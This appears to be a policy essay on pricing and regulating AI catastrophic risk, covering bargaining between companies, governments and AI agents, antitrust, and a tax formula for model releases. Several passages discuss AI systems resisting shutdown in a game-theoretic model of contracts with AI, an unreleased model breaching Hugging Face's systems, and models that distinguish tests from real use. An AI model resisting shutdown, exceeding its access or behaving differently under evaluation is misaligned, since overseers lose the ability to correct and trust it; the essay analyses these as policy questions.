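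All of this assumes that a price would be the right solution if the parties could agree on one, which many people reject. Suppose a man points a gun with a thousand chambers and one bullet at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and he leaves $10,000 on the bedside table. By the regulators' figure, that is full payment for a 0.1% risk of death. Most people would still say he had seriously wronged the stranger, even if he had left $20,000.

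The legal scholar Madison Condon argues in *Is Climate Change an Externality?* that judges treated smoke as a wrong long before economists treated it as a cost. Their nuisance rulings rested on moral ideas about what neighbours owe each other, not on efficiency, and she contrasts this with Coase's view of harm as reciprocal. She also points to the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which requires limits strict enough to protect public health and doesn't ask for an "optimal" amount of pollution. Its Senate sponsors thought that polluters should meet the standard or close. Carmakers had no affordable way to comply until the threat of closure pushed them to invent the catalytic converter. If she is right about that history, estimates of what safety costs are too high when made beforehand, because companies haven't yet had to look for a cheap method.

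An economist would reply that everyone puts others at risk without asking them. Every driver adds a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, and a rule against all unconsented risk would forbid driving along with most of medicine and industry. The gunman seems monstrous partly because his act is pointless, whereas an ambulance speeding through a town may put its residents at risk for a good reason. Someone who refuses to name a price still has to choose. Some pollutants do a little harm at any level, so an official who sets a limit above zero has accepted some deaths, and the value this puts on a life can be calculated afterwards. A tax doesn't have to treat the risk as acceptable either, since a tax of $3.4 trillion on one release would work as a ban.

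The comparison with driving is a good reply to an absolute rule against imposing risk without consent, but it is a weaker defense of AI developers. Drivers and pedestrians are mostly the same people at different times, and they share the benefits of the roads. A few AI companies would impose risk on billions of people, many of whom may never use their products. The $10 million value of a statistical life comes largely from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, so it is based on people who agreed to a risk, unlike the people the objection concerns. The stranger also might not receive the $10,000, because the usual economic test passes a project if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't, and the revenue from a Pigouvian tax goes to the treasury.

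Both arguments can be right about different amounts of risk. A charge makes sense for the small risks people impose on each other all the time, but above some level the law can forbid the gamble, as it does with the gun. Neither the moral objection nor the economist's reply gives a figure for that level.

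## Could AI companies, governments or AI agents bargain in the public's place?

Bargaining over AI risk fails largely because hundreds of millions of people would have to find one another, agree on terms and sign. The heads of six AI companies or the envoys of two governments could meet tomorrow. Some writers also expect that AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, will soon negotiate for everyone at almost no cost, and two scholars want AI systems to sign contracts of their own. Each arrangement would make one part of reaching a deal easier but leave another as hard as before.

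### A pact among companies

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web, in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, reported that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the whole industry. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request and points out that the signatories are asking for preparation, not for a change of pace now.

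*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by being selfish whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither were. A pact would get the companies out of this, because each would trade its own restraint for the others', and no money would need to change hands. In Coase's terms, every company is both the rancher and the farmer, because its rivals' models endanger it too.

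Such a pact is easy to negotiate, but it counts only the harm that the companies do to one another. The developer in the earlier example bears $1.1 billion of the $3.4 trillion expected loss from a release that adds 0.1% to the chance that everyone in the United States dies. If six such companies made a pact, they would together bear $6.6 billion of the expected loss from a release by any of them. They would agree to stop a release that earns $5 billion, which the developer would have made on its own. But they would allow one that earns $10 billion, though the expected loss to the country is 340 times that profit.

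The companies might also hold back for reasons unrelated to safety. If $4.5 billion of the $5 billion came from customers who left the other five, the group would gain only $500 million from the release and might agree to drop it even if it were perfectly safe. Customers would then lose a better product. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published before Amodei's September essay, raises a similar suspicion about his calls for regulation. It predicts that the regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

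Antitrust law exists to stop companies from agreeing to compete less, and it has no obvious exception for safety. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy, dangerous buildings, but the court refused to consider whether competition was good for safety and left that question to Congress. A Lawfare article on AI concludes that a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure the industry could take and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. The same writer had argued earlier that uncertainty about the law, real or perceived, discourages companies from working together on safety, and that policymakers could give them clearer protection.

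American companies are, however, allowed to lobby together for a law that would restrain them all. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the lobbyists want to hurt their competitors. This may be partly why the July signatories addressed their request to Washington, though they would need a government anyway to reach companies in other countries.

### Who would check?

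The companies would still have to know whether the others were keeping the pact. Suppose a two-year pact is worth $1 billion a month to a company, and cheating earns it $3 billion a month until the others notice and the pact collapses. If the company cheats from the start and inspectors catch it after two months, it gains $6 billion and gives up $24 billion. If they take a year, it gains $36 billion for the same loss. Even inspectors who catch cheating within two months can't deter it near the end, because a company with less than six months of the pact left has less than $6 billion to lose. A pact therefore works better with no fixed end date, or with a large fine for cheating.

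Fast progress makes this worse. If automated research let a party that broke the agreement build a permanent lead in two months, the others' threat to start racing again would not deter it, because they would start too late to catch up.

Several proposals try to make checking easier. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out an earlier scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when they find them. In a survey it cites, 93% of 51 experts agreed that a lab should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In a letter of 4 September 2026 on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the writers called on the labs to immediately set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The writers didn't want it to replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster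 than governments could act.

The National reports that Dario Amodei wants governments to have more authority over particularly dangerous AI deployments. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed on its own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A bargain could plausibly begin this way, with one company making an unconditional offer and a rival matching it. However, neither commitment limits how fast either company may develop AI. Evaluators could tell whether a company was keeping a pact to slow down, but the two companies have not made one.

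On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can sue a company for breaking it, so a company that does risks embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later. If the companies receive anything in exchange, it is probably the government's willingness to hold off on regulation.

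These arrangements would also bind only those who join. A company outside the pact could use the pause to catch up, which would give the members a reason to leave.

### A deal between governments

A government can compel companies that would not join a private pact voluntarily. The US government did so in 2026 without bargaining. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Governments have more trouble bargaining with one another, because each fears that the other will pull ahead if it slows its own companies.

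Two governments would take far more of the risk into account than any group of companies would. The table extends the earlier example to a model that adds 0.1% to the chance that everyone on Earth dies, valuing every life at $10 million.

| Who makes the deal | Expected loss they bear |
|---|---|
| One developer | $1.1 billion |
| Six developers | $6.6 billion |
| United States | $3.4 trillion |
| United States and China | $17.4 trillion |
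| Whole world | $80 trillion |

The United States and China have about 22% of the world's people, so a deal between them would leave out more than three quarters of the loss. Even so, if their governments really valued their own citizens' lives at this rate, they would stop nearly every release that a world government would stop, because hardly any release could be worth $17.4 trillion to the two countries. The omission matters more for smaller risks, which the two countries might accept in exchange for profits that they keep.

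In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. Reuters and other outlets reported that the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such talks make it easier for each side to learn what the other wants, and a channel for incidents might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But neither country has offered the other any restraint. Trump said in the same week that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", which leaves his negotiators with little to trade.

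A bargain may need side payments if restraint costs one country more than the other. Suppose a pause costs the United States $300 billion, because it is ahead, and costs China $100 billion. Each values the other's pause at $250 billion. If both pause without a side payment, China gains $150 billion and the United States loses $50 billion, so the United States refuses. A payment of $100 billion from China would leave each of them $50 billion better off than with no pause. China could pay through lower tariffs or a supply of minerals, but its government would find it hard to defend rewarding the country that is ahead to its own public.

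Governments have made such bargains before. In the early twentieth century, hunters were destroying the fur seals of the North Pacific, mostly by killing them at sea. In 1911, Japan and Canada (for which Britain signed) agreed to stop hunting at sea. In return, the United States and Russia, which owned the main breeding islands, gave each of them 15% of the skins they took on land. The treaty lasted about thirty years, until Japan withdrew. It had four parties, the skins were easy to divide, and a government that cheated could kill some seals but could not end the world or gain a lasting advantage over the other three.

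Negotiators have also paid for restraint in nuclear weapons, with less success. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. AI may be easier to monitor than uranium in one respect, because training the largest models takes many specialized chips, which inspectors could locate and count. Inspectors would have more trouble noticing a company that got the same result from fewer chips.

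The 6.3 billion people outside both countries would benefit from any project that a US-China deal stopped, without contributing to the deal. They would have a stronger complaint if the two governments agreed on what to allow, since they would bear most of the risk and might get few of the profits. Some of their governments could also invite developers to move to their countries, which is a problem for taxes too.

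### Agents that bargain for everyone

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes that people bargain for themselves through personal AI agents. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. He argues that governments impose blunt rules because people can't easily find one another, state exact terms and make a deal binding. Under his proposal, everyone would have an agent that knew their preferences well and could negotiate instantly with millions of other agents.

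He gives the example of a parent whose child has asthma. The parent's agent charges diesel trucks a fee for using the street, and a truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour and takes the cheaper option. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the fastest route to the hospital, the other agents waive the fee for her. The agents put a price on the harm themselves, so no official has to set one.

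Krier also proposes a remedy for holdouts. Suppose a property developer wants to put up an ugly building and needs every nearby homeowner to agree. The owners form a bargaining club, and each privately tells its software the least they would accept. The software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that owners then do best by answering honestly, because exaggerating may prevent the deal and everyone gets the same price anyway.

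This doesn't quite work when everyone must agree. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $150,000 in total. The common price has to be $30,000 to satisfy the third owner. If she claims that her minimum is $45,000, the developer pays $135,000 in total and she gets an extra $15,000. She risks losing the sale because she doesn't know the developer's limit, but so does any seller who holds out for more. Paying everyone $20,000 would remove her incentive to exaggerate, but it would force her to accept less than her real minimum.

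Krier suggests reducing the voting weight of people who keep naming absurd prices, or charging them a regular tax on the price they claim. An owner who claims his house is worth $10 million in order to block a building would pay tax on $10 million. Any group that vetoes a project would also have to compensate the people harmed by the veto. These measures would discourage holdouts, but someone has to impose them on unwilling owners, so the bargaining is no longer purely voluntary.

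Faster negotiation also doesn't solve the problem of private information. The proofs that bargaining breaks down when people can misstate their values already assume that negotiation takes no time or effort. An agent that faithfully serves its user will misstate the user's values when doing so benefits the user, and it will also advise the user to free ride. No agent could take instructions from people who are not yet born.

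Krier acknowledges that somebody must first decide who holds which rights, such as whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. This choice matters even when bargaining is easy. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs the cash now, and people often demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. Krier would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. For AI, that means starting from a law that mostly lets developers release what they like.

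Krier also wants the state to remain as a "framework guarantor" that enforces contracts and protects people from violence. But the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that the Coase theorem doesn't carry over to politics, because a ruler can't credibly promise not to abuse his power tomorrow when nobody can enforce a contract against him. Any deal between the US and China would have the same problem. Krier hopes that public records of every deal, automated audits and monitoring for corruption would deter abuse, which is reasonable in a country whose courts and press are already fairly free.

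Krier excludes catastrophic risk from the scheme. Someone who wants to release a pathogen isn't a market participant with whom others can bargain, he writes, and if a discovery let one person threaten civilization, "this is not an externality to be bargained over!" He would have the state prohibit such actions outright. His examples are deliberate attacks and discoveries that make attacks easy. An AI company that sells a useful product and adds a small chance of disaster is a market participant, so it falls somewhere between the cases he would leave to bargaining and those he would prohibit. Krier doesn't say how large the chance must be before the state should forbid the risk instead of pricing it.

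Commenters on the Cosmos Institute blog doubted that the essay's proposal would work even for ordinary harms. One worried that somebody with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever enforced the rules. He argued that rich people would have better agents, and that AI agents may differ in intelligence far more than people do. Krier's essay had anticipated part of this. Krier expects agents to become as cheap and equal as phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he would give poorer people vouchers for an agent. But phones don't negotiate against each other, and in a negotiation a slightly better agent can win most of the gain even if both are cheap.

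Other readers argued that some transaction costs are useful. Applying for a job used to take effort, so an application showed real interest, but AI now lets people send hundreds of customized résumés. Easier bargaining may also bring companies so many requests that answering them all isn't worthwhile. The reader who raised this problem wanted fairly large institutions to mediate between individuals and the market, which would bring back some of the representatives that Krier hopes to do without.

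*An Economy of AI Agents*, by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, surveys how AI agents might change markets and what rules and institutions those markets would need. The published *Comment on "An Economy of AI Agents"* draws on Coase's 1960 article and on work about relational contracts, which are agreements that people keep because they value the relationship rather than because a court would enforce them. These contracts are central to the proposal that AI systems should bargain for themselves.

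### Contracts with the AI itself

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let AI systems that are about as capable as people, but have different goals, make contracts, own property and sue for damage done to them. Today the law treats an AI system as the property of the company that made it. A company that finds its AI pursuing goals the company doesn't share will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI will have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and they count shutting the system down as a human attack.

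| What happens | Humans get | AI systems get |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only humans attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Only AI systems attack | 0 | 5,000 |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it could have had. This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. The paper acknowledges that other assumptions would produce a different game.

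Humans and AI systems can't simply sign a peace treaty, because a breach might leave no court to enforce it. A contract for a developer's restraint has the same problem. Giving AI systems a right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either. Humans would give something up every time they respected that right, so an AI would expect them to withdraw it as soon as it became inconvenient.

By contrast, a court could enforce small trades like any other contract. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for some computing power. In the model, an honest trade gives each side a payoff of 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, and an attack ends the trading for good. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, so peace is the better choice for both. Both might still attack if each expects the other to strike first, but the authors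 think legal rights would help reassure them.

The model leaves out discounting, the lower value that people put on later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would in general just require more trades, but this holds only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series of them adds up to 5,000, and with any steeper discount the total stays below that. At one trade a week, 0.06% comes to about 3% a year. A yearly chance of more than 3% that humans will cancel an AI's rights has the same effect on its calculation as a steeper discount, so on these numbers the AI would do better to attack, though larger trades would make peace more stable.

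Peace also depends on people having something to sell. An AI might maintain its own servers better than any technician, but if an hour of its time is worth $1,000 elsewhere, it gains by paying a technician $250 to do maintenance that would take it an hour. Salib and Goldstein think this could last long after AI systems surpass people at every task. They accept that it would fail with a system so powerful that it faced no such trade-offs, or one that needed the energy that keeps people alive. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence, such as lower levels of religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other. Those traders were roughly equal in power, but people and advanced AI systems may not be.

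Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't establish whether the public agreed to the danger. The model treats "humans" as one player with one set of gains and losses, so it can't represent a company that takes the profit while others take the risk. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the interests differ, writing that the risks of shutting down an AI are "mostly externalized" by the company that does it. They also say that it might be wise to forbid creating such systems until somebody can make them safe, if that were feasible, but they ask what to do if companies build them anyway.

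The contracts would also have external costs. Suppose a computer owner sells an AI some computing power for $1 million, and the extra power adds a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI eventually kills everyone. The expected loss is eight lives, or $80 million at the regulators' figure of $10 million per life, and it falls almost entirely on people outside the contract.

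## Can anyone calculate the right tax on an AI model?

A tax needs nobody's signature, but some official has to decide how much to charge. For the release of one model, the amount is the ex-ante tax described earlier, less any external benefits:

tax = added probability of catastrophe × external damage − external benefits

The added probability is the model's marginal catastrophic risk, or how much releasing it changes the chance of a catastrophe. External damage is the total loss minus the small part that the developer would bear. External benefits are whatever the model gives to people other than the developer. A developer that has to pay this tax profits from a release only if society as a whole, including the developer, can expect to gain from it. When the external benefits exceed the expected external damage, the tax is negative, and the state should pay the developer.

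Economists use the same reasoning for other risks. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a paper on the danger of relying too much on AI, derives a three-part tax. One part is the added chance of a crisis multiplied by the loss.

If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The table below applies the formula to that loss alone, leaving out benefits, deaths abroad and people not yet born. Companies seldom disclose what a training run costs. Dario Amodei said in 2024 that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, compared with $100 million for their predecessors, and that runs costing $10 billion or more might follow by 2025 to 2027. The last column uses $5 billion as a guess for the cost of a training run in 2026.

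| Added probability | Tax | Tax per American | Compared with a $5 billion training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $3.4 billion | $10 | 0.7 times |
| One in 10,000 | $340 billion | $1,000 | 68 times |
| One in 100 | $34 trillion | $100,000 | 6,800 times |

A large company could pay $3.4 billion and pass some of it on to customers. A tax of $340 billion would stop almost any release, and $34 trillion is more than the US economy produces in a year. So the formula is of little use unless the official knows the probability fairly well.

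### No past catastrophes to count

A car insurer can count last year's crashes, but for rarer losses, such as hurricanes, insurers can use a compound Poisson process. This model assumes that disasters arrive at random at some average rate and that each does a random amount of damage. The expected loss is the rate times the average damage. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers this model for frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, but the model first needs a list of possible disasters. Even an obvious one, such as an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon, is hard to describe, and a very capable AI system might find strategies that nobody has thought of. The paper also quotes the view that machine-learning researchers have no agreed standards for quantifying catastrophic risk.

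The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without an event, we can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is below 3/*n*. If developers have released 300 powerful models without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk per release is 1%, which is consistent with every tax in the table. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 releases without a catastrophe. The rule also assumes that all releases are alike, but new models can do things that old ones couldn't. For human extinction, the record would be clean whatever the risk, because nobody would survive to record it.

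Engineers who assess nuclear reactors handle a similar problem by breaking an accident into steps. For a pandemic started with an AI's help, an official might estimate the chance that somebody tries, that he gets past the model's safeguards, that the model supplies the knowledge he lacks, that he makes the pathogen, and that health authorities fail to contain it, then multiply the five to get the probability. If the official knows each one only to within a factor of three either way, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 12 either way. A best estimate of one in 10,000 then means a tax between $29 billion and $4 trillion.

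Near misses can help people estimate a risk if they know how often such incidents end badly. Air traffic controllers learn a good deal from planes that almost collide. AI has had near misses too. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Nobody knows whether one such incident in a hundred or one in ten million would lead to something irreversible.

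The risk also depends on how long a model stays in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates "step hazard", the danger of creating a stronger model with unknown properties, from "state hazard", the danger that builds up each month a model is in use. A single charge on the day of release has to cover both, so the official must guess how long the model will stay in service. At a state hazard of one in a million per month, the expected damage is $82 billion over two years of use and $408 billion over ten. A company that shuts down a model running on its own servers can ask for a refund, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep it.

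Gan also points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. A developer that spends $1 billion on safety ought to pay a lower tax, but the official can't say how much lower.

### What rivals would have released

The smoke from each additional car does about as much harm as the smoke from the one before, but the risk an AI model adds depends on which models already exist. The first company whose model can design a dangerous virus may add a great deal of risk, while the tenth may add almost none, because anyone who wanted the virus could already use the other nine models.

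The first company's contribution to the risk also depends on its rivals. Suppose the capability adds a risk of 2 in 10,000 for each year it exists. If a rival would have released it six months later anyway, the first company has added a risk of 1 in 10,000 and owes $340 billion. If the rival was three years behind, the first company owes six times as much. The official therefore has to know the rival's secret plans and whether the first company's success made the rival hurry.

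Even an official who knew all this could get a bad result from the formula. For example, two companies might each be ready to release a model that would earn $100 billion. Either model alone adds a risk of one in 10,000, and a second adds no further risk. If company A expects B to release, A's model adds no risk, so A owes no tax and releases it. B reasons the same way. The treasury collects nothing, the companies earn $200 billion, and the public bears an expected loss of $340 billion. If each had expected the other to hold back, each would have faced a tax of $340 billion and stayed out. Splitting that tax, at $170 billion each, would keep both out, but only if the official can tell which companies belong in the group.

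AI companies already judge their models against what is available elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's rule that a model is at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters the company has described. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after assessing that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's regular risk reports assess both overall and marginal risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the case in which a model is dangerous but adds little danger because other models are dangerous too.

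The comparison is right in principle, but it can miss small increases. If a hundred releases each add a one-in-a-million risk, together they add one in 10,000. Exact taxes of $3.4 billion each would collect the full $340 billion. A rule that taxes only detectable increases would collect nothing, because no test can detect a change of one in a million and each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

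For open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the same comparison with existing tools and reports that most evaluations still don't make it systematically. A comparison on release day also can't determine how much harm a model will cause, because people can retrain a downloaded model in ways that weaken its protections.

A release can even lower the risk. Suppose a rival's model has all the customers and carries a risk of three in a million a year. A safer model, which would carry one in a million if everybody used it, wins half the market. The total risk falls to two in a million, and the formula gives the safer company a subsidy of $3.4 billion a year. But if the rival responds by rushing out a successor that is twice as dangerous per customer, the total rises to 3.5 in a million, and the safer company owes $1.7 billion a year instead. Anthropic's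 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a similar argument, warning that if careful developers pause, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This may well be true, but every developer can say it about itself, and an official can't observe what would have happened without the release.

### What would the damage be?

Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) addresses the size of the loss in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spending 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) every year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to fight Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of around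 0.3%.

In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety, and safety spending lowers the chance of extinction. He should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to him than another dollar of consumption. This gives a rule:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a cautious 0.01 for effectiveness and a risk of 1%, the result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. The March 2025 draft also solves the model more exactly, and its answers move a lot with the assumptions:

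| Case | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk within ten years, half of it removable | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9% |
| Baseline, counting one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion as at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

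The best amount to spend on safety is different from the right tax. If no research could make a dangerous model safer, Jones would spend nothing on research. The tax should still equal the whole expected damage, because the developer can remove the risk by not releasing the model. So the simulations in which the best spending is zero don't support a zero tax.

The figure of $3.4 quadrillion could be lower or higher. Jones uses a lower value for a life lost ten years from now, because the person will by then have fewer years left. He discounts $7.5 million by 1% a year, which leaves about $6.8 million per life, or $2.3 quadrillion for the whole country. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, asks whether human extinction is the same as the deaths of all individuals. The value of a statistical life assumes that someone who dies in an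 ordinary accident can expect his children and his country to go on. Extinction would remove that expectation, which would make it worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

The $10 million figure also suits small risks better than large ones. People are used to paying $10 or $1,000 for a little more safety, but few could pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, however much they wanted to. The $34 trillion in the table comes from applying the method beyond the evidence that supports it.

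### Counting people not yet born

To include one future generation, Jones adds as many future people as are alive now and values each of their lives at twice a current life, because a newborn has more years ahead than the average 40-year-old. This triples the damage to $10.2 quadrillion and raises the cost of a one-in-10,000 risk from $340 billion to $1.02 trillion.

If the official counts more than one generation, the answer depends on how steeply they discount lives lost in the distant future. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. At $10 million per life, the loss from extinction would be $36 trillion for each year of births it prevented.

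| Discount rate | Damage added by future births | Tax at one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | $1.2 quadrillion | $460 billion |
| 1% a year | $3.6 quadrillion | $700 billion |
| 0.1% a year | $36 quadrillion | $3.9 trillion |
| None | No limit | No limit |

With no discounting, if people would otherwise have gone on being born forever, any added risk of extinction, however small, justifies an unlimited tax. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to basing policy on arguments of this type. Longtermists hold that improving the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Shulman and Thornley say one prominent version of the argument would have governments reduce existential risk even if that placed extreme burdens on people alive today. They think a democratic government can't follow that argument and doesn't need to, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis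 already implies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. An official could reasonably leave future people out of the calculation and treat the resulting tax as a minimum.

### What the model does for other people

The official also has to subtract the benefits. Some go to customers, who may value a model at much more than its price and would lose that gain if a tax stopped the release. Others go to people who never buy anything, such as patients who take a drug that the model helped to discover. Suppose one release brings customers $30 billion beyond what they pay and brings everybody else $20 billion. At an added risk of one in a million, the tax is $3.4 billion minus $50 billion, which is a subsidy of $46.6 billion. At one in 10,000, it is a tax of $290 billion. The result is a subsidy when the risk is below about one in 68,000, and the benefits barely change the tax when the risk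 is far above that.

Medical advances could shift that line a long way. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year. If AI brought forward a complete cure by one year, the lives saved would be worth $6 trillion, more than the expected damage from a 0.1% chance of killing everyone in the country. Counting years of life would give a smaller but still enormous figure, because most cancer patients are old. An earlier paper by Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

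The calculation also depends on what rivals would have done. If another company's model would have led to the cure six months later, the release should be credited only with the lives saved in those six months. A developer may argue that its rivals would have released something just as risky anyway, but then it can't claim the full benefits, since the rivals would have supplied most of those too.

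### What companies and surveys measure

Since 2023, several AI companies have issued safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model at the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and a model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI believes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is a serious warning, but it doesn't include the probability that someone will use Astra this way or an estimate of the damage.

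Anthropic also defines its thresholds in words, such as AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. Its threshold for automated research comes closest to a number. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is the likely reason. Neither condition measures the probability of disaster. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

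The labels also differ from company to company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that frameworks vary in how they define risk tiers, how often they require tests and how much margin they leave below a threshold. Companies can also change their frameworks, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own. If a government taxed models by these labels, companies would be setting their own tax rates. The system cards that companies publish with new models describe test results and safeguards in detail, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the test results less reliable.

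In November 2026, OpenAI suggested that a more exact measure, perplexity, is the nearest thing to an IQ score for a model, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI Is Ready to Give Up Superintelligence If Humanity Cannot Control It* (2026, in Ukrainian). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower score is better. Inspectors could measure it precisely, but OpenAI cautions that such scores don't guarantee that people can control a model. Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks if only one had good safeguards.

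At best, all these measures rank models by danger, which is not enough to set a tax rate. If everyone agreed that model B is more dangerous than model A, the risks could be one in a million for A and one in 100,000 for B, which means taxes of $3.4 billion and $34 billion. The same ranking fits risks of one in 10,000 and one in 100 equally well, which means taxes of $340 billion and $34 trillion. A government can still tax B more than A, much as many countries tax spirits more heavily than beer. But the rates would be a political decision, and a developer's response to them would not show whether its model was worth the risk.

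Survey respondents do give probabilities, but for AI as a whole. Jones cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer for existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the average was above 10%. Forecasters with the best records gave lower figures in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the specialists. Gan's model uses figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's worked example, an 18-month rush to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything carries a 75% chance of losing control. The highest of these figures is about 200 times the lowest.

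Lashkari lists several reasons to distrust the survey answers, including overconfidence and the effect of question wording. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, who thought the survey asked how much to worry instead of analysing the risks carefully. The questions covered outcomes such as extinction and permanent human disempowerment, and there is no standard price for a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything.

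Even an official who knew the exact risk from AI as a whole would still have to divide it among models. If the total is 5% and 500 models contribute equally, each adds a 1 in 10,000 risk and the tax on each is $340 billion. If ten of those models account for all of the risk, each of the ten adds a 1 in 200 risk and is taxed $17 trillion, while the other 490 are not taxed.

### Uncertainty and a tax of zero

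A government that doesn't tax an AI model has in effect set the tax at zero, which is too low if the model adds any risk beyond its benefits. A US federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about carbon dioxide in 2007. The highway safety agency had set fuel standards for light trucks and given no value to cutting carbon dioxide, because estimates of the damage varied so widely. The court accepted that there was a range of values but held that the value was "certainly not zero".

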